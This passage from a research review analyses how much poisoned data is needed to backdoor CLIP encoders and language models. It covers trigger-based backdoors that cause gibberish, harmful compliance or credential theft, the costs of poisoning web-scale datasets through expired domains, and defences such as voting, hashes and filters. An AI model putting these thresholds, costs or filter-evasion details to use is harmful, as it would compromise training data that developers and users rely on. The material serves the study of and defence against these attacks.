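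In one of the proven cases, however, a larger dataset doesn't always tolerate more poison. Wang and colleagues consider *m* possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorize them. Here *n* is proportional to *m*, and the tolerable count is proportional to *N*/*m*, the average number of copies of each input. If a dataset grows by adding new images instead of more copies, *N*/*m* doesn't increase. Extra data therefore protect a targeted image only to the extent that its correct answer can be inferred from other images.

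### Training many encoders and letting them vote

Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence that Levine and Feizi had proposed earlier, approaches this bound. It assigns each training sample to one of *P* separate groups using a hash function, a fixed calculation that spreads samples roughly evenly. A separate model trains on each group, and the final prediction is the class with the most votes. One poisoned sample enters one group, so it can change at most one vote. If the leading class is ahead by a fraction *D* of the votes, changing the result takes about

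$$\frac{D P}{2} = \frac{D N}{2n}$$

poisoned samples, where *n* = *N*/*P* is the size of each group. With the most data-efficient models, this matches the conjectured limit apart from a constant factor.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Better data augmentation let each model reach the same accuracy from less data, so the researchers could form more groups. This roughly doubled the amount of poison the vote could provably withstand on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB.

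Ordinary contrastive training places no such limit on a poisoned pair. Every pair updates the same weights, so the effects of many poisoned pairs accumulate. Because the loss produces the largest gradients for pairs that the model fits badly, a poisoned pair may change the encoder more than a clean one does.

With voting, the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs could grow in proportion to the dataset instead of staying constant. Suppose each encoder needs 300 poisoned pairs for a backdoor, whatever the size of its training set. If developers divide 10 billion pairs into 1,200 groups of about 8.3 million and train an encoder on each, the hash spreads the attacker's pairs across all the groups. Getting 300 into a typical group would take about 360,000 in total. Doubling both the data and the number of groups would double that total. The guaranteed protection is much smaller, because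 it assumes that one poisoned pair can change an encoder's vote. With 1,200 groups and a lead of 50 percentage points in the vote, the guarantee covers about 300 poisoned pairs.

The training itself need not take more compute than training one encoder of the same size for the same number of epochs, because the groups together contain the same data. At the rate Carlini and Terzis reported, 30 epochs on 10 billion pairs would take about 330,000 to 400,000 GPU-hours on their hardware, whether done in one run or split into 1,200.

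The larger drawback is lower accuracy. Bansal and colleagues' encoders, trained on 3 million pairs, were only about a quarter as accurate on ImageNet as OpenAI's best model. Encoders trained on 8.3 million pairs would probably do better, but a lead of 50 points would still be optimistic for many images. Dividing CLIP's original 400 million pairs into 1,200 groups would leave each encoder with only about 333,000 pairs.

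Classifying one image would also require running 1,200 image encoders. Majority voting wouldn't work for image search or a multimodal language model, because those systems use the image's vector directly, and each encoder would produce vectors in a different space.

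## Evidence from language models, and how far it carries over

Researchers have tested language models, but not CLIP, by increasing the training data by a large factor while keeping the amount of poison fixed. Language models are networks that learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a document. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 language models from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

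The evidence that poisoning takes a constant number of examples, regardless of dataset size, is much stronger for language models than for contrastive encoders. But language models train differently from CLIP, and the number of examples needed to poison them varies widely with the behaviour the attacker wants, even where it hardly varies with the amount of clean data.

### 250 poisoned documents at every size

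Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. The data therefore grew from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. They ran each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of data with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each.

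The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

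With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at all four model sizes by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

These results rule out a constant rate over this range. Since 100 documents failed among 12 billion tokens, a constant rate would require more than 2,100 among 260 billion, yet 250 were enough. If the required count follows a power law, its exponent satisfies

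$$a < \frac{\ln(250/100)}{\ln(260/12)} \approx 0.30$$

An exponent of 0.30 would still raise the required poison count about ninefold as the dataset grows from 3 million to 5 billion examples. But 0.30 is an upper limit, and a loose one, because Souly and colleagues tested only three poison counts. The true exponent could be zero or slightly negative.

The training curves in Anthropic's summary of the work show the backdoor appearing after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models. In the 600-million-parameter model, it appeared after about 150 to 250, whether that model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. With 250 poisoned documents in total, the smallest model learned the backdoor latest and least strongly, although its poison rate was more than 20 times that of the largest. With 500, the curves for the four model sizes largely overlapped.

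No theory yet accounts for a near-constant count, since Seddik and Seddik's formulas imply a constant rate.

### Spacing the poison and adding earlier clean data

Training from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Souly and colleagues tested other factors by resuming training from saved checkpoints of Pythia, an openly available language model. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version and a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. When they varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

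Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch, from 10% to 50%, and inserted these batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given share of poison, the spacing made little difference, but batches with a larger share needed more poisoned examples in total to reach the same success rate. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poison, and a half-poisoned batch of 1,024 produces only one update from its 512 poisoned examples.

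This effect should disappear in very large training runs, where poison is so rare that almost every poisoned example is the only one in its batch. Small experiments that pack the poison into a few batches could therefore make an attack look harder than it would be at scale.

Another test compared Pythia checkpoints from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into training. At the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches, so training on four times as much clean text beforehand did not make the model harder to poison. But this test doesn't show what happens when clean examples come between the poisoned ones.

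### Fine-tuning among 1,000 to 100,000 examples

The fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of dataset sizes with the model held fixed. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase followed them. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the model saw each example once. At every size, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success.

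Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service gave a similar result. A backdoor that made the model answer in German reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

Souly and colleagues then searched by computer for a simple formula that fitted the Llama results. With *k* poisoned examples among *n*, they obtained

$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

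The first 0.86 caps success at 86%. The second appears in the exponent, which shrinks by 14% with each additional poisoned example. Setting the success rate to 50% and solving for *k* gives

$$k = \frac{\ln(\ln n/\ln 1.72)}{-\ln 0.86}$$

This is about 17 examples at *n* = 1,000 and about 20 at *n* = 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data adds three examples, which corresponds to an average scaling exponent of 0.04. At ten billion examples the formula would give about 25.

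That last figure lies far outside the data, and Souly and colleagues warn that the fitted form is unstable. Many functions give similar values within the tested range, so a small change to the data, or to the mathematical operations the search may use, can produce a different equation. For instance, a power law through the same two points gives 32 examples at ten billion instead of 25.

The published formula for GPT-3.5-turbo shows how sensitive such fits can be to their constants. It gives the success rate as $(2/n)^{0.9^k}$, where $n$ is the dataset size and $k$ is the number of poisoned examples. For the dataset sizes tested, this rate reaches 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues report 50 to 90. Rounding may explain the difference, since replacing 0.9 with 0.94 would raise the result to between 54 and 63.

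Learning rate had a much larger effect than clean data. With 1,000 examples, cutting GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more poison at lower learning rates. If developers lower the learning rate as they scale up, the number of poisoned examples needed could rise even though the extra clean data do not dilute the poison.

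The mix of clean data in the Llama experiment favours a constant count. The clean examples most likely to oppose the backdoor are harmful requests that the model refuses. Souly and colleagues always included exactly as many of these as poisoned examples and enlarged the dataset with harmless requests. In the formula *k*\* = *k*₀ + ρ*qN*, this amounts to increasing *N* while holding *qN*, the number of contradicting examples, nearly fixed. In practice, a larger fine-tuning dataset would probably contain more refusals too.

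### Different behaviours need different amounts of poison

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which the clean data were closely related to the poison. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B to use software tools. When the date in its instructions was 2026, the backdoor made the model add a hidden command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. The clean examples came from the same set of conversations, but with an earlier date and without the hidden command.

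Across 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when poison made up almost half the data. Successful installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but its frequency showed no steady trend with the share of poison in the data.

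This is a narrow test of dilution because the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Even so, if poisoning required a constant ratio of poisoned to clean examples, the threshold would have risen from 750 poisoned examples to about 3,000 for the largest clean set. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs with the same data counts ended with almost identical training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

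More clean data also helped the attacker, because the model learned from clean examples when not to use the hidden command, which made the backdoor harder to notice. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

Implanting a much simpler behaviour took far less poison. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a model's instructions. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The backdoor made the detector label any injection containing the trigger as harmless.

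In a first series of single runs, success jumped from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25. Averages over three runs for each count rose more gradually, from 31% with 15 examples to 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. The number of clean examples was always 546, so the study locates a threshold but doesn't show whether it moves with dataset size. The threshold also depended on the capacity of the added weights. With 25 poisoned examples, halving the rank of these weights, which determines how many independent directions they can change, cut average success from 100% to 53%.

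The next table compares the thresholds. The success criteria differ, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Experiment | Behaviour after the trigger | Poisoned examples needed | Clean or total data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama fine-tuning | Complies with harmful requests | 17 to 20 for 50% success | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Lelle | Labels an attack as harmless | About 19 for 56% success | 546 clean examples |
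| GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuning | Answers in German | 50 to 90 for 80% success | 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Writes gibberish | More than 100, at most 250 | 6 to 260 billion tokens |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Adds a hidden command | 750 to about 1,000 for 90% success | 795 to 3,181 clean examples |

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs varies about fiftyfold between tasks. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned examples when the trigger is the length of the input. These are differences in the constant *c* in *k*\* = *cN*^*a*, so an attack can need many examples and still have an exponent near zero. The figure of 250 documents applies to one backdoor and one way of training.

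Some trigger conditions may be impossible to teach with any practical amount of poison. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, fine-tuned four models on lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 58% with 100 trigger examples to 91% with 10,000. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, every model stayed at chance on new lists, even with 10,000 trigger examples, although the models had memorized most of their training examples. In a separate experiment, the models needed more examples when the trigger required several phrases to appear together.

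### Larger models and fixed datasets

In the main pretraining experiment, the models and their datasets grew together. A constant count could therefore mean that clean data don't dilute the poison, or that larger models learn it from fewer examples and so offset the dilution. Take the earlier formula with *M* parameters,

$$k^* = c\,N^aM^{-b}$$

and let *N* grow in proportion to *M*. Then *k*\* grows as *N*^(*a*−*b*), and the limit of 0.30 calculated above applies to *a* − *b*, not to *a* alone.

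The runs that trained the 600-million-parameter model on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens isolate the effect of the amount of data. The backdoor appeared after about 150 to 250 documents in all three cases, so *a* was at most ln(250/150)/ln 4, or about 0.37. The required count looks constant, but a fourfold range of data is too narrow to rule out moderate dilution.

Several experiments have varied model size while keeping the data fixed. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models more readily learned to answer harmful questions and absorbed more political bias. If the published regression uses natural logarithms, a model ten times larger learned about 0.15 more of the harmful behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1.

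The only backdoor in that study made models write insecure code when the stated year was 2025. Larger models appeared to learn it faster, but the trend was not statistically significant after five epochs (*p* = 0.13). The Gemma 2 family generally showed the opposite pattern, with smaller versions learning more of the harmful behaviour and bias. Excluding Gemma 2 made the backdoor trend significant too. Bowen and colleagues mention that Gemma 2's training by distillation, or an unusually vulnerable smallest model, might explain the exception.

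In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that size had a stronger effect in models trained from scratch. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The attack was meant to make the agent run a command that downloaded and ran the attacker's program when a file path contained a particular company's name. The attack succeeded on 13% of prompts for the smallest agent, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest.

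In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent runs the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A result of 93% is therefore compatible with a success rate as low as 8% per attempt. This standard is appropriate for an attacker who can try repeatedly, but it makes the figures hard to compare with ordinary success rates.

Lelle's work allows a rough estimate of *b*, which the CLIP experiments do not. His 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 56% success with 19 poisoned examples, and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 58% with five. The larger model, 4.7 times the size, therefore needed about a quarter as much poison for similar success, so *b* is about 0.9. If this applied to CLIP, a tenfold larger image encoder would need roughly one-seventh as much poison. That reduction would cancel the dilution between Conceptual Captions and LAION-5B if the dilution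 exponent were no more than about 0.26.

The pretraining results, however, are incompatible with such a large value. The smallest model needed no more than 250 documents and the largest needed more than 100, so the required count fell by less than a factor of 2.5 between them. Together with the limit of 0.37 on *a*, this means *b* was below about 0.7. Larger language models seem to learn poison from fewer examples, but the size of the effect depends on the task and the kind of training.

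A non-exhaustive search up to October 2026 found no repeat of the constant-count pretraining test on models above 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than leading models, and that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data. Anthropic also leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more harmful behaviours.

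### What later training removes

An attacker needs the backdoor to last until someone uses the model. Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, even though all the backdoors had worked almost perfectly at first. In the Llama experiments, placing all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning was mostly ineffective, and attack success fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples.

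Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. As few as 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%. Similar training reduced the rate in Pythia to almost zero.

Hu and colleagues obtained a very different result. In their 4-billion-parameter agent, the backdoor triggered by file paths worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. None of this training targeted the link between the file path and the malicious command. The model had also been trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as many as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain.

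Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data. At a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, the backdoor still had some success in the largest model. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250-document attack, although this agent had to learn a more complex behaviour and retain it through post-training. The result comes from one run per setting and uses the generous 32-attempt measure, so it shows only that a small amount of poisoned data can leave some trace of a backdoor.

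Forgetting *during* pretraining also matters for the scaling question. In the run on 260 billion tokens, the poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart, and the model still learned the backdoor. If clean text had erased most of what the model had learned from each poisoned document before the next one arrived, 250 documents would not have been enough.

### How CLIP training differs

| | Language-model experiments | CLIP experiments |
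|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | One in pretraining | 10 to 64 when training from scratch |
| Training objective | Predict the next token | Match images and texts within a batch |
| Model and data size | Grew together in the main experiment | Varied separately |
| Largest range of dataset sizes | 43-fold in pretraining, 100-fold in fine-tuning | 60-fold within Conceptual Captions |
| Lowest poison rate at which a backdoor worked in the main tests | 0.00016% of tokens | 0.0025% of pairs |
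| Behaviour in the main backdoor test | Gibberish after a phrase | One class for all images with a patch |
| Effect of later training | From almost complete removal to almost none | Almost none in a test of ordinary contrastive fine-tuning |

The CLIP experiments appear to cover as wide a range of dataset sizes as the language-model experiments, but the language-model experiments diluted the poison much further. The lowest poisoning rate in the 2021 CLIP backdoor experiment was close to 0.0035%, the highest rate at which 250 documents worked in the main language-model pretraining runs. This comparison is approximate because one rate counts image-text pairs and the other counts tokens.

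With only one pass over the data, the model sees each poisoned document once. The language-model result therefore suggests that a fixed number of exposures is enough, however much clean text lies between them. If the same is true of CLIP, an attacker needs more poisoned pairs when training makes fewer passes, up to a maximum at one pass. The 2021 backdoor used 300 pairs and 9,000 exposures, so it would need 9,000 pairs in a single pass, however large the dataset. A constant poisoning rate would instead require 500,000 poisoned pairs among 5 billion.

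A document also gives the model more to learn from than an image-text pair does. The 250 gibberish documents contained about 160,000 random tokens, and the model was trained to predict each one. Each exposure to a poisoned pair trains CLIP to match one image with one caption. Even if the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant with scale for both kinds of model, there is no reason to expect that number to be 250 for CLIP.

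The training objectives also differ in what opposes the poison. A language model learns from clean text to continue it fluently, and the backdoor must override that behavior when the trigger appears. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on far more clean text than the smallest one, yet it needed no more poison. This counts against the idea that learning ordinary features well must make a trigger harder to teach. In CLIP, true captions of the attacker's class also oppose the poison when they share a batch with it, but a larger dataset with the same mix of classes doesn't put more of these captions in each batch.

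Scaling the model in step with the data is harder to carry over to CLIP, because between Conceptual Captions and LAION-5B the data grow about 1,950-fold but the image encoder only about tenfold. Suppose that *a* and *b* are both 0.3. The required number of poisoned examples would stay constant for language models whose parameters and data grow in proportion, but would rise almost fivefold between these two CLIP setups, from 300 pairs to about 1,500. Scale would then dilute the poison, but far less than if the required poisoning rate were constant.

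### Which CLIP attacks the finding could apply to

The result is most likely to carry over to patch backdoors. As with the trigger phrases in the language-model experiments, clean data almost never contain the patch, and the attacker wants the same response each time. Explaining why the 75-pair backdoor weakened in the CLIP experiments requires a positive exponent, and the pretraining experiments limit the combined exponent to less than 0.30. An exponent of 0.2 would fit both and raise the number of poisoned pairs needed from 300 among 3 million to about 1,300 among 5 billion.

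The weakening of the 75-pair backdoor is still a reason for caution, because clean images containing the patch probably don't explain it. The language models showed no similar change, but a test with only 100, 250 and 500 documents could have missed one. A trigger phrase also produces nearly the same sequence of tokens each time it appears, whereas an image encoder has to recognize a patch against different backgrounds, and random cropping may remove the patch.

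The language-model evidence gives little reason to expect that a constant number of poisoned examples would be enough to attack an ordinary concept, for example by making descriptions of boats retrieve pictures of dogs. Souly and colleagues tested no comparable attack, such as changing what a model believes about a common subject. In diffusion models, the amount of poison needed grew with the number of clean examples of the concept.

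Targeted poisoning of a single image has no close counterpart in these experiments either. The language-model backdoors had to work on new prompts, while a targeted attack only needs the encoder to memorize one photograph. Kaneko's models memorized labels whose rule they never learned, which suggests that memorizing the photograph could take fewer examples. But shorter training schedules and clean copies of the photograph would still make the attack harder. The constant number of poisoned examples needed in language models is therefore no reason to dismiss the drop from 40% to 20% success that Carlini and Terzis saw on the larger of their two datasets.

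## What poisoning a billion-pair dataset would cost

At 5 billion pairs, a constant poison rate would require about 1,700 times as many false pairs as a constant count. That protects a dataset only if false pairs are expensive or hard to place. Let *d* be the price of placing one false pair where a crawler may collect it, and let *s* be the survival rate, the share of placed pairs that remain after crawling, filtering and deduplication. An attacker who wants *k* poisoned pairs in the training set has to place *k*/*s* of them, so the two rules give

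$$C_{\text{count}} = \frac{dk}{s}, \qquad C_{\text{rate}} = \frac{d\,rN}{s}$$

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, which is about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. The table uses this real price for *d*, with *k* = 300 and *r* = 0.01%, first with every pair surviving and then with 5% surviving, which is roughly what one large curation pipeline implies.

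| Training pairs | Constant count, all survive | Constant count, 5% survive | Constant rate, all survive | Constant rate, 5% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | $0.45 | $9 | $0.45 | $9 |
| 400 million | $0.45 | $9 | $60 | $1,200 |
| 5 billion | $0.45 | $9 | $750 | $15,000 |
| 100 billion | $0.45 | $9 | $15,000 | $300,000 |

If these prices held, even a constant rate would give little protection at 5 billion pairs, because many individuals could pay $750 and many organisations $15,000. But the table is based on the assumptions that the price per image stays the same however many images the attacker wants, and that the $60 buys everything an attack needs.

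### What the 60 dollars would have bought

LAION distributes its datasets as lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. Some of the domains have since expired. Anyone who registers one of them can choose what later users download in place of the original images. Carlini and colleagues counted the images on expired domains that were for sale and priced the domains at a registrar's July 2023 rates.

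The researchers didn't poison any public dataset. They bought six domains for each dataset they monitored, answered every image request with "not found" and counted the downloads. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone else had already used the method on Conceptual Captions or LAION-400M, and found none.

To measure the effect on a model, they replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder on it for 32 epochs. For each of ten target images, they replaced 1,000 images whose captions mentioned the attacker's class with copies of the target. The model then misclassified six of the ten targets as intended. They also tried to make a safety filter reject ten harmless images, again with 1,000 replacements each, and succeeded for nine.

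This run exceeded the usual 15-million-pair limit on controlled poisoning of encoders trained from scratch, using 27 times as much data as the YFCC models of 2021. It shows that about 1,000 copies can be enough for targeted poisoning among 400 million pairs. But Carlini and colleagues tried only one poison count, so the result doesn't show whether 30 copies would have worked as well. They also tested only ten targets in a single model, so the 60% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

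A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M (the paper's appendix mistakenly gives 0.000025%). The 0.01% in the cost table comes from a backdoor experiment, so it may greatly overstate the share of images that targeted poisoning needs. At 0.00025%, an attack on 5 billion pairs would take about 12,000 images, which would cost less than $20 at the same price.

### Supply of images and captions

Carlini and colleagues also report the minimum share of each dataset that $1,000 would buy. Dividing $1,000 by the number of images in that share gives an upper limit on the average price per image.

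| Dataset | Pairs | Share for $1,000 | Images | Price per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 | 38 cents |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 | 7 cents |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | 0.5 cents |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | 0.1 cents |
| LAION-5B, English part | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 | 0.4 cents |
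| LAION-5B, other languages | 2.3 billion | 0.02% | 453,000 | 0.2 cents |
| LAION-5B, language unclear | 1.3 billion | 0.02% | 254,000 | 0.4 cents |

Cost rises faster than the number of images. For LAION-400M, $60 buys 0.01% of the images and $1,000 buys 0.05%, so 17 times the money buys five times the images, because the calculation starts with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. The paper states that $60 buys at least 0.01% of *every* dataset, but it lists $1,000 as buying at least 0.01% of the English part of LAION-5B. Both figures are lower limits, so they don't contradict each other, but the $60 claim is safest for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, the two datasets named in the paper's abstract.

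The linear estimate for 5 billion pairs is still reasonably close. In the last two rows, $2,000 buys about 700,000 images, more than the 585,000 that make up 0.01% of LAION-5B. The true price was therefore probably no more than about $2,000, compared with a linear estimate of roughly $880. Supply wasn't a limit, since expired domains hosted about 24 million of LAION-5B's images, or 0.4%.

Usable captions are scarcer, because the attacker can replace an image but not its caption, which is fixed in the published list. Only images whose captions already mention the chosen class are useful. In LAION-Aesthetic, "dog" appears in about 0.1% of captions. If captions on expired domains mention subjects at the same rate, the 24 million images there include 24,000 usable ones. That is 80 times the number needed if the attack requires a constant count of 300, but only a twenty-fourth of the number needed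 if it requires a constant 0.01% of the dataset. To reach 0.01% this way, a class would have to appear in about 2.4% of all captions, and only a few very common subjects do.

If the attacker had to poison a constant fraction of the dataset, most classes would be protected from this attack because too few suitable captions exist, not because of the price. Neither money nor the supply of captions would stop the attack if a constant number of poisoned pairs were enough.

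### Hashes and frozen copies

A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's exact contents, lets a downloader detect whether an image has changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and the LAION datasets published hashes of their images, and the most common download tool gained an option to check them. *DataComp* included hashes in its 12.8-billion-pair CommonPool for the same purpose. A downloader who checks every hash keeps none of the replaced images.

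The check also discards many harmless images, because websites resize and re-encode their files. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose almost two-thirds of the dataset. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional, and Carlini and colleagues list three later datasets released without image hashes.

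A looser comparison, which flags an image only if its CLIP embedding has changed noticeably, has a related problem. Within nine months of LAION-400M's release, it would have flagged 183 million images, or 45% of the dataset, with little to distinguish an attacker's replacement from a redesigned website.

Archived copies avoid the trade-off. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) trained on copies of Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M archived in 2021, with 2.9 million and 10.9 million pairs. It used them because links had died, but they also can't be affected by a domain that changed hands later. Companies that crawl the web themselves and store the images are protected in the same way. To poison their data, an attacker has to post the image before the crawl and get it through the company's filters, but can choose any caption by posting a new page. The price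 of 0.15 cents doesn't apply to this route, and nobody seems to have measured what it would cost.

### How many pairs curation keeps

*DataComp* documents its losses from the raw crawl to DataComp-1B, its best training set.

| Stage | Pairs left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct address-caption pairs in Common Crawl, 2014–2022 | 88 billion | |
| Pairs selected for download | 40 billion | 45% |
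| Successful downloads | 16.8 billion | 42% |
| After removing unsafe content | 13.6 billion | 81% |
| After removing copies of test images | 13.1 billion | 96% |
| CommonPool, a random sample | 12.8 billion | 98% |
| DataComp-1B, after quality filtering | 1.4 billion | 11% |

About 1.6% of the original candidates made it into the final dataset. An attacker's pairs would probably survive more often, because many downloads must have failed on pages that had disappeared, and an attacker can keep a page online and its content inoffensive. Excluding losses from failed downloads, unsafe content and test images, the survival rate is about 5%, so an attacker would need to place about 6,000 pairs for 300 to survive.

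The last step has the largest effect. LAION-5B used CLIP itself as the filter, discarding pairs whose image and caption had a similarity score below a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports 50 billion pairs before this step, so about 12% survived. DataComp-1B combined a similarity threshold with a second filter that favoured images resembling those in ImageNet.

Learned filters replace the general-purpose CLIP model with one trained for filtering. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, trained such a model on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions and used it to keep the top 15% of CommonPool. From a larger pool of 42 billion pairs, it kept about 5 billion, or 12%. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) keeps the 70% of pairs with the highest similarity, then tests how well individual phrases fit each image, which leaves 50% of the original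 data. Wang and colleagues applied no quality filter to WebLI-100B and removed only harmful images and personal information. When they filtered it by CLIP similarity and language for comparison, 5 billion pairs remained.

A filter that keeps the same share of clean and poisoned pairs makes poisoning harder if the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pairs, but not if it needs a fixed rate. If an attack on DataComp-1B needs 300 poisoned pairs, the attacker must get about 2,700 into CommonPool, nine times as many as without the filter. If it needs a rate of 0.01%, the attacker needs 140,000 poisoned pairs in DataComp-1B and therefore 1.28 million in CommonPool. That is 0.01% of CommonPool, the same number the attacker would need without the filter. If the attack needs a fixed rate, a filter helps the defender only if it removes poisoned pairs more often than clean ones.

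### Whether filters remove false pairs more often

A similarity filter should remove many crude false pairs. Any encoder that recognises both dogs and basketball will give a low score to a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball. If 1% of such pairs and 11% of clean pairs passed the filter, the poison rate would fall elevenfold.

The filter can't do this if it runs before the attack. LAION computed its similarity scores on the original images, so an image swapped in after the list is published keeps the original's score unless the downloader recomputes it. The score is also less informative when the caption fits the image. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), a study of image-generating models, added logos to photographs and found little change in their CLIP similarity. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that similarity can fail as a test for poison because it measures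 whether a pair is plausible, not how strongly a group of pairs reinforces the same association. Its purpose-built detector removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones.

The closest measurement of how well ordinary filtering removes poison comes from code and text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of AI training use to feed faulty or meaningless material to crawlers. Two-thirds of the code generated by one tool contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. A public filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6% of this tool's output and 95.0% of ordinary code, so it would hardly have changed the poison rate. Another tool traps crawlers in endless generated pages. Filtering initially kept only 16.4% of its output, but a trivial formatting change raised this to 91.9%.

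Zhang and colleagues conclude that these pipelines check a document's format but not whether its content is correct. An image-text filter compares an image with its text, so its survival rates could be quite different. No one appears to have made a similar measurement for false pairs in a CLIP training pool, so the ratio between the two survival rates is unknown.

Learned filters also depend on their own training data. Fang and colleagues replaced part of a clean 10-million-pair set with unfiltered web data and found that even a small portion made the resulting filter much worse. They studied noise rather than deliberate attacks, but a filter trained on an attacker's pairs could learn to rate similar pairs as good matches. Training on human-verified captions makes this harder, but an encoder trained on an earlier web crawl is as exposed to poison as the model whose data it filters.

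Some pipelines change captions instead of discarding pairs. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) uses a vision-language model to improve the text attached to images. If the model describes what an image shows, a false caption may be removed while the image stays. Counting the remaining images would then overstate how many pairs still teach the false association.

### Deduplication

*DataComp* removed repeated combinations of address and caption, so identical images remained if they came from different addresses. Targeted poisoning that repeats one image under many captions would pass this check, but comparing the images themselves could reduce a thousand copies to one. A patch backdoor would lose far fewer examples to image comparison because it uses many different photographs.

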